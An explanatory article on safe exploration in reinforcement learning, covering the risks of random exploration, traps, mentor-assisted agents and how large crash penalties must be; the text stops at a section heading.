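# Designing reward objectives for learning agents that must explore

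## Why learning agents explore and what damage exploring can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts without being shown the right action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more over time. Whatever it acts on is called the environment, which could be a video game, a warehouse floor or its own motors. An agent has to try actions before it can know what they do, and some of those trials go badly. A bad trial in a video game loses points, but a bad trial on a real helicopter may destroy the aircraft. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to let agents learn without such serious losses. Much of it concerns the objective, which is what the agent should maximise, and within what limits, while it still knows little.

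*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical problems about accidents. Some of the five arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, but an exploring agent can do harm even when the objective is exactly right, because it acts on too little data. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

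### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and picks an action, such as a voltage for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, a single number that may be negative. A Markov decision process describes this interaction mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward for every combination of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects them. The agent usually starts without knowing the rule.

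A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a third reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting keeps the return finite when the task never ends, but it also gives distant harm less weight. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 fifty steps from now lowers the return by less than 8. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so an accident that ends all its future reward lowers its return by only 20, unless the designer adds a penalty.

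Most learning methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew the true values under the best policy would only need to take the highest-valued action in every state.

Many tasks come in episodes, such as one game or one attempt to grasp a block, and after each episode the environment is reset to a starting state. In a simulator, the reset takes almost no effort. A simulated drone can crash thousands of times while it learns, but a real one cannot, as Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Somebody has to carry a real machine back to its starting position, so engineers try to avoid resets. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot for reinforcement learning research that can keep going after it rolls onto its back, provided its knees have their full range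 of movement. Its task is to walk back and forth, which keeps it in view of the camera and means that people rarely have to retrieve it.

### Three ways to explore

An agent learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose it faces two slot machines. The first always pays 1. The second pays 10 on a fifth of its pulls and nothing otherwise, so it averages 2. If the agent tries each machine once and sticks with the better result, there is a four-in-five chance that it gets nothing from the second machine. It will then play the first one forever and earn half of what it could have on average. More data from the first machine will never correct this mistake. To correct it, the agent has to explore, which means taking an action that looks worse on present knowledge to find out whether it is.

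In epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with probability ε, often 0.1 or less, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. For robots with continuous controls, the equivalent is to add a new random number to each motor command at every step. Random exploration is popular largely because it needs no model and no measure of uncertainty. However, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, observed that this kind of noise in motor commands often works very well in simulation but makes real robots move in jerks, which leads to poor exploration or even damage to the robot.

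Another approach is optimism about the unknown, in which the agent assumes that unfamiliar actions earn high rewards and tries them. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how the R-max algorithm does this. The agent builds a Markov decision process from what it has seen so far, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition it does not yet know well, and plans as if that model were true. It then either finds something good or learns that nothing good was there, and the bonus disappears. This is far more efficient than relying on chance, but it makes a place the agent has never visited look as attractive as the best place in its world, whatever is really there.

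Coherent exploration means sticking to one experimental course of action for a long stretch. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) shows why this matters with a chain of N states. A small reward lies near the starting end and a large one at the far end, so the agent finds the large one only if it moves the same way many times in a row. Step-by-step random moves mostly cancel out. The paper shows that any such shallow method needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes in expectation, which is 1,123 episodes for 21 states and more than a million for 31.

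Their remedy was a neural network with several output heads, each of which makes its own estimate of the action values. The heads start from different random settings, so their estimates differ most for actions the agent has seldom tried. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it throughout. If that head happens to overrate the far end of the chain, the agent walks all the way there and learns what it is worth. With this method, learning time grew slowly as the chain got longer, and across 49 Atari video games the agent reached human performance about 30% faster on average than with the standard method. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) describes a much simpler method, in which the agent repeats each random action for a random length of time. This also improved exploration on a large set of tasks.

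Amodei and colleagues wrote that a bad policy chosen coherently "may be more insidious than mere random actions", but they gave the point only one sentence and did not test it. The chain illustrates a possible mechanism. A random walker rarely gets far from where it started, so it mostly meets dangers near its usual path. An agent that follows a mistaken idea for a whole episode can reach a danger thirty consistent steps away, and nothing in the method makes it turn back.

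Measurements on a simulated robot arm partly support this. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove the arm with noise alone, first with independent noise at each step and then with noise that was increasingly correlated over time. The average farthest reach of the gripper in a 50-step episode rose from 24.5 cm to 61.4 cm, while jerk, their measure of how abruptly the commands change, fell by a factor of 19. Correlated noise therefore puts less strain on motors and gears, but it can also push the arm into the limits of its workspace. Which kind of exploration is more dangerous seems to depend on whether the hazard is wear in the machine or an object half a metre away. Designers have reason to choose correlated noise in either case because, averaged over four simulated tasks, 37 of the 48 correlated schemes tested learned significantly more efficiently than independent noise. However,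 none of them significantly improved final performance, and 15 learned more slowly on one task, picking up a block and placing it.

### Three kinds of damage

Exploration can damage the agent itself. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that random exploration on a small legged robot called D'Kitty required tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors. Limiting the power to the motors ended the need for replacements. Such damage takes time and money to repair, but the agent usually works again afterward.

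A trapped agent has no way back to good outcomes, even if it is undamaged. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulates a Mars rover that starts on fairly flat ground between a hill it cannot climb and a crater it can enter but not leave. An agent exploring at random there eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The remaining kind of damage is harm to the surroundings or to people. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model write control programs for real robots and improve them by practice. During practice, one robot swung its base into a cabinet, and in another mishap an elbow hit a camera. A person could have been standing in either place. An agent that acts through software can similarly harm other people's data and services.

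A single event can damage the agent, trap it and harm a bystander, as when a helicopter crashes onto somebody. The distinction still matters when designing the objective, because each kind of damage affects the reward differently. A broken motor tends to lower the reward quickly, since the robot stops collecting it. A trap removes only future reward, which discounting has already made small. Harm to a bystander need not affect the reward at all, and unless the designer includes it, the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that avoids it.

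Much of the theory of exploration assumes there are no traps. The usual assumption is ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, or as Moldovan and Abbeel put it informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that theorists normally assume either ergodicity or a reset after every episode. Under either assumption, an agent can ignore risk and try everything, because later gains will always make up for early losses. Ergodicity does not hold for a helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash, so the efficiency guarantees that rest on it do not hold either. Moldovan and Abbeel thought the same was true of most physical systems, which would break before exploring to any reasonable extent.

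### A walk along a cliff

The risk from random moves adds up quickly. For example, an agent walks ten steps along the edge of a cliff, and at each step it can move forward, back, inland or over the edge. It has already learned to rate the right move highest at every step, but it uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring this policy and moving at random, and a random move has a one-in-four chance of being the fatal one. The risk per step is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the walk takes exactly ten such steps, ignoring detours caused by harmless random moves, the agent survives with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.776. It therefore falls on about 22% of its walks and has about a 92% chance of falling at least once in ten walks.

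This calculation does not depend on the quality of the learned policy. Lowering ε only delays the problem. With ε = 0.01 the risk per walk drops to about 2.5%, but after a hundred walks the chance of a fall has again reached 92%, and the agent has gathered information at a tenth of the rate. A safe final policy is therefore not enough, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe too.

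The agent's route affects how often it falls. If it walks one row inland, it falls only after two bad random moves in a row, which happens on roughly 0.6% of walks. Whether it learns this route depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of each action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, assumes that only the best moves will follow, so the agent settles on the short path along the edge and keeps falling off. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, accounts for the moves the agent will really make, including random ones, so the agent learns the longer way round. In the classroom version of this problem, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and Sarsa collects more reward during learning even though the rewards and the exploration are the same for both. But both algorithms learn where the cliff is by sending the agent over it, which is acceptable in the exercise because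 a fall puts the agent back at the start.

An optimistic agent would do worse at first. Until it has stepped over the edge, it rates that move as highly as any other it knows, so it steps over deliberately. If it cannot generalise from one spot along the edge to the next, it has reason to step over at all ten spots.

### Where hand-written rules stop working

The obvious way to prevent a fatal action is to forbid it, and many projects do. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter whose program overrides the learned policy when the helicopter gets too close to the ground, and spins the propellers to gain height. The rule works because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The program can detect the danger from the helicopter's height alone and remove it by climbing.

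A designer cannot list every way that an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation might fail, because failures may come from combinations of events that nobody has seen or thought of. Even in an ordinary house, a designer can miss some failures. In trials by Huang and colleagues, the agent wrote itself a safety check for clear space before every turn of the robot's base, but only after the robot had hit a cabinet. Adding a rule after each accident is tolerable when the accidents are that minor, but it does not help when even one accident is unacceptable.

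More general safeguards still depend on human foresight or supervision. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls in training by handing control to a recovery controller, but someone has to design the safe region by hand, and the controller can fail. A person who watches the robot and takes over in hazardous states can deal with dangers that no one listed, but Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the need for constant vigilance limits the length and scale of training.

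Amodei and colleagues concluded that complex tasks need a more principled approach, and they described six:

- Change the criterion from average reward to one that gives more weight to rare disasters, such as the worst case, the probability of a very bad result, or the variance of the return.
- Give the agent expert demonstrations, so that it needs little exploration of its own or can stay close to behaviour that already works.
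- Do as much of the exploring as possible in simulation, and use what the agent learns there about danger to make it more cautious in the real world.
- Confine exploration to states where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves time for a rescue, as when a quadcopter practises high above the ground.
- Use a trusted policy and a model of the environment to rule out any action from which the trusted policy could not recover, which permits a dive as long as there is time to pull out.
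- Have the agent ask a human before risky actions, which works only if it can tell which actions are risky and can find something safe to do while it waits.

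## What the agent must know before its first trial

Five of those six approaches give the agent a source of knowledge other than trial and error, such as demonstrations, a trusted policy or a person to ask. The remaining approach, changing the criterion, provides no such source, so no criterion can prevent a fatal first mistake on its own, however heavily it weights disasters.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two worlds. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 every time, and action B leads to a trap where the agent receives no reward forever. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it picks A with probability p, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so its risk is at least one half in at least one of the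 worlds.

A penalty of a million for entering the trap does not help, because the agent does not know which action leads there. An agent that judges actions by their worst case finds the same worst case for both. A third action, such as waiting, would help only if the agent knew it was safe.

Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is how much an agent loses while learning compared with a reference policy, often the best possible one. They are normally satisfied if regret is sublinear, meaning the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. An agent in Kosoy's trap loses 1 at every later step, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both worlds. Kosoy adds that algorithms with the usual guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they go through phases of random exploration.

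### Agents that must try everything

A designer could set a weaker goal, called asymptotic optimality. The agent must eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation, even if it could have done better from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal leads to ruin in a dangerous environment.

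Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and never restarts. The value of a policy π after a history h, written V^π(h), is its expected return from then on, rescaled so that the maximum reward for ever has a value of 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could reach from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows, in every computable environment, which means every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate as precisely as needed. For weak asymptotic optimality, the gap only has to go to zero on average over time. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal once it does as well as anyone could at the bottom of a pit.

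The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the value close to 1 for good. An event, such as the agent's destruction, stays accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action would bring the event about, within a set number of steps, with a probability of at least ε. Under No Heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, see every event either happen or become inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer fatally harm itself. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

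The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a certain ledge four times, with poor results, and never jumps again although it keeps returning to the ledge. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the fifth jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both environments, so it would not jump in that one either, and it would fall short of the optimum every time it passed the ledge. But it must approach the optimum in every computable environment, so it must jump a fifth time, and by the same argument a sixth, and so on. If each jump has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 jumps and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

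One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it does not cover agents with weaker aims. For example, an agent may start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and maximise its expected reward. Such an agent may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never start to give a reward. At the first step there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1, so a policy of trying it once has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. After a failed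 attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is about 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying. It may miss a large reward as a result, but it no longer has to try every dangerous action.

Whether the agent gives up in time depends on its prior. In the experiments of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents with a badly wrong prior believed a risky world was mostly safe and kept choosing a slot machine that gave high rewards but contained a trap. An agent that planned for a range of probabilities lost much less in that setting. However, when the chance of a risky world was only 1%, its caution made it lose substantially more than the ordinary agents.

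### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, designed to do at least as well, in the long run, as a mentor, which is a human or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. Mentee follows its own plan most of the time and explores only by handing control to the mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero.

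In experiments, Mentee ran on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while following its own plan if it has generalised badly. Pessimistic agents with a mentor try to address this weakness.

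Kosoy had proved a stronger result for a simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the world and the mentor. The mentor has to be "sane", which means it never takes an action that enters a trap and, in every state, has at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long term.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not ruled out. If the mentor might take the action under every one of them, the action must be safe, because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. If the mentor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent hands over to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. With the right settings, the upper limit on average loss shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4),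 while the number of handovers grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Planning sixteen times farther ahead therefore halves the limit on average loss and requires about twice as many handovers. The agent can approach the best possible policy even if the mentor seldom takes the best action, but it learns more slowly from a weaker mentor.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, changed what the agent maximises. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs,

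μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent should make this product as large as possible.

An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through all of them. At 99.99% per round, the chance is about 90%. If the agent added its payoffs instead of multiplying them, the totals would be nearly equal, at 999 and 999.9. An agent that is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one also has a total of 999, but its product is 0.

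*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses rewards that multiply over time, which are typical in biology and chemistry. With such rewards, what typically happens to one agent differs from the average over many. For example, suppose an agent's stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many agents, the stake grows by 5% a round, but a typical agent loses about 5% of its stake a round.

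Regret in this setting is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not only the average per round, to go to zero as T grows. In ordinary learning problems, 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds would be a good result, but if each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent would almost certainly cause one. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

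The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, there are cases in which regret approaches 1. In those cases, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe and the other becomes slightly risky towards the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section. The agent can ask in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries very little risk, but there are hundreds of thousands of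 them, and the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is less than 1 in 50,000. A finer division creates the same problem for an agent that asks more often, as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### When a limited number of questions is enough

The positive result rests on two assumptions. Local generalisation means that what the mentor does in one situation is a fair guide to similar situations. If x is the present input and x′ an earlier one, then

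|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, an agent that copies the mentor's earlier action gives up at most 0.005 of its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round.

The example with the sections already satisfies this inequality, so the mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. It must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and that has a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The class of policies that answer yes above some threshold and no below it has a VC dimension of 1, but in the example with the sections the dimension grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if no small group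 of inputs comes up too often. If an adversary may choose each input in response to what the agent has done, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the threshold policies do not meet.

For two possible actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. The agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
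2. In each round, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If it has not asked, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes which action this policy proposes.
4. It searches its stored answers for the most similar input at which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
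5. If the stored input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As tasks get longer, the agent tightens the distance limit, and the total risk from its mistakes goes to zero.

The rate depends on n, the number of measurements that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In a million rounds, that comes to about 100,000 questions for n = 1 and 720,000 for n = 10. The share of rounds with a question goes to zero in both cases, but extremely slowly with ten measurements.

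This agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward, in Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the difference between the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the agent enters a trap on its first step and the mentor does not, the agent's regret grows at every step afterwards, though the agent could still be asymptotically optimal.

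Plaut and colleagues' proof treats drifting away from states the mentor would reach as a kind of catastrophe. Over T rounds, an algorithm with total regret of at most R in the survival problem then loses at most (T + 1)R in reward, so if R goes to zero, the average loss per round does too. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, that means about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10. They do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

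### Mentors, distances and delays

All these guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. A mentor who is 99.9% safe per round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use a learning agent for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it. But the mentor does not have to understand every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. By contrast, a person who only blocks the agent's bad actions would have to recognise such a sequence in time.

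The measure of similarity is harder to get right. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent must be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, though it does not need a full description of what makes situations alike. Their proof assumes that the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method does.

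An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for prior knowledge. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a test in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right wall. In the test it was elsewhere, and the agent could ask an expert for help whenever it was less sure of its next action than usual. Help improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the far wall, when it had already gone wrong. If there had been a cliff along the way, the agent would have asked too late.

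Asking also takes time, and many agents may need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. At a public hearing reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge had also delayed its hotline for first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

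The same thing could happen to agents that explore, though the cars were not exploring. The theorems limit how many questions one agent asks over its lifetime, but not how many agents ask in the same minute, and they assume that the answer arrives before anything else happens.

*Learning When Not to Learn* does without a mentor, but its agent must start with a policy that works in familiar situations and must always be able to decline to act, which earns exactly 0. The agent uses the policy only within a certain distance of what it knows, and stops using it in any region where the results are clearly harmful. It learns from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, and its regret is sublinear as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution. If all of them are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can achieve this, and the agent should never act. The assumption that doing nothing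 is safe needs checking in each case. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but the cars in San Francisco blocked traffic when they waited.

### Choosing a source of knowledge

Before choosing any rewards or penalties, a designer has to decide where the agent will get its knowledge of danger, and each of the usual sources is incomplete.

| Source | What it gives the agent | What it can miss |
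|---|---|---|
| Rules | Forbidden states and actions | Dangers that nobody listed, especially combinations of events |
| Demonstrations | Examples of behaviour that works | Situations the demonstrator never got into, including how to recover from a mistake |
| Logged data | The results of past actions | Actions nobody took, and disasters too rare to appear in the log |
| A simulator | Trials in which even a fatal mistake does no harm | Hazards that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
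| A mentor | A safe action for the situation at hand | Dangers the mentor does not know about, and emergencies that leave no time to ask |
| Similarity between states | A way to reuse what is known about one situation in another | Small differences that change the danger abruptly |

Rules take the least effort in simple cases, such as a helicopter that must not fly too low. A mentor is more useful when people can recognise a danger but cannot write it down, and Kosoy preferred this option because much human knowledge is partly intuitive. If the task moves too fast for the agent to ask a mentor questions, the agent needs its knowledge in advance, from demonstrations, logs or a simulator. Similarity cannot replace any of these sources, because it only extends knowledge the agent already has from elsewhere.

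Some recent algorithms start from a complete policy that the designer already knows to be safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent falls back on such a policy whenever its own would be too risky, and still achieves sublinear regret. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that the agent will have at least one safe policy to choose from in every episode, but only if it starts with one. The designer still has to obtain that first policy, for example by training it on demonstrations or in a simulator.

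Combining sources can also reduce how much the agent needs from each. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no data, so its mentor has to answer questions about every kind of situation the agent meets. They expect that logged data collected beforehand could significantly reduce the number of questions.

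## Penalties and limits for catastrophic actions

An agent that knows something about danger still needs a reason to avoid it. The simplest is a penalty, a negative reward the agent receives whenever a catastrophe happens. Any ordinary learning algorithm can handle penalties, but the designer has to choose how large to make them, and they usually need to be larger than one would expect.

### How large a penalty has to be

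Suppose a shortcut earns an agent an extra reward of b but causes a catastrophe with probability p. If each catastrophe costs C, the shortcut changes the expected return by b − pC, so the penalty deters the agent only if

pC > b

If the shortcut's benefit b is 2 and the probability p of a catastrophe is 0.001, the penalty C has to be above 2,000 to make the shortcut a losing choice on average. With a penalty of 1,000, which is 500 times the benefit, the agent would still earn more on average by taking the shortcut every time.

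Published rewards have fallen far short of what their designers presumably wanted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates how nine reward functions for self-driving cars score two trips. In one, the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score. The paper also works out the crash rate at which each function rates driving no better than staying parked. None of them demands safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

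If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, it breaks even at one crash every C kilometres. With a penalty of 100 points, a car that crashes every 110 kilometres still scores better than a parked one. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

One argument for small crash penalties is that a large one may teach an unskilled agent never to move, since at its skill level staying still does earn more reward than driving. The paper suggests starting the agent with a better policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as its driving improves. Raising it gradually makes sense in a simulator, but on a real road the agent would have the weakest incentive to avoid crashes when it drives worst.

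Large penalties also slow learning. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that the variance of the return grows roughly as pC². If the shortcut above carries a penalty of 4,000, it is worth −2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 126 per attempt. The agent needs some 16,000 attempts to estimate that average with a standard error of 1, causing about 16 catastrophes along the way. For driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered an accident probability of one in a billion. The penalty then has to be far more than a billion, and an agent would need a billion drives on average to see a single accident.

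No penalty deters an agent that cannot yet predict the catastrophe, as in Kosoy's two worlds. An agent that can learn about the shortcut only by taking it has a 37% chance of receiving only the bonus the first 1,000 times.

### Delays before the failure

When a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, the driver can no longer prevent the collision, even though it has not happened yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable. The penalty comes only after the decision that made the collision inevitable, and discounting reduces the penalty over that delay.

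Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be if failure follows at most H steps after the fatal decision. In their model, actions have predictable results, and an agent that fails stays in the failed state and pays C at every step from then on. Rewards otherwise lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that makes the fatal decision can at best collect r_max for H steps and then pay C forever, which gives a return of

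(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty works if even this is better than the best unsafe return. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The table below gives the smallest sufficient penalties for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ).

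| Steps before failure | Penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version. If the time to failure has an upper limit and results are predictable, some finite penalty makes the best policy perfectly safe wherever safety is possible, and any larger penalty gives the same policy. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the delay before failure, so a short-sighted agent may need an enormous one. In practice, though, a huge penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

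Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that recalculates the penalty C from the rewards seen so far. The agent also learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined sequences of ten steps, so it receives the penalty even for failures that it only imagines. In simulated running tasks, where a failure usually meant that the robot fell over, the algorithm earned at least as much reward as several earlier safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the failures. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower learning. The agent still failed sometimes, partly because it collected its first data by acting at random.

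Chance makes the problem harder, because a good action can also end badly. Suppose a good action leads to failure with probability at most p, and a bad one leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Thomas and colleagues sketch a formula for this case. For rewards between 0 and 1, and risks as small as those below, it is enough to have

C > (1 − qγ^H) / (qγ^H − p)

With p = 0.001, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the penalty per step has to be about 10 if bad actions fail at least a tenth of the time, and 123 if they fail at least a hundredth. If qγ^H is no larger than p, the formula doesn't give a penalty, so the designer can rely on it only when bad actions are clearly riskier than good ones.

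*The Oversight Game* (2025) reaches a similar condition for an agent that can ask for approval and a human who can oversee it, each at a cost. Every unsafe policy must cause a violation with probability at least η, and the penalty must exceed the combined cost per step divided by (1 − γ)η. If the combined cost is 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty must exceed 10,000 for η = 0.01 and a million for η = 0.0001. An agent that randomizes its actions can make the probability of a violation arbitrarily small without making it zero, so no finite penalty excludes all such policies.

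### Networks that forget disasters

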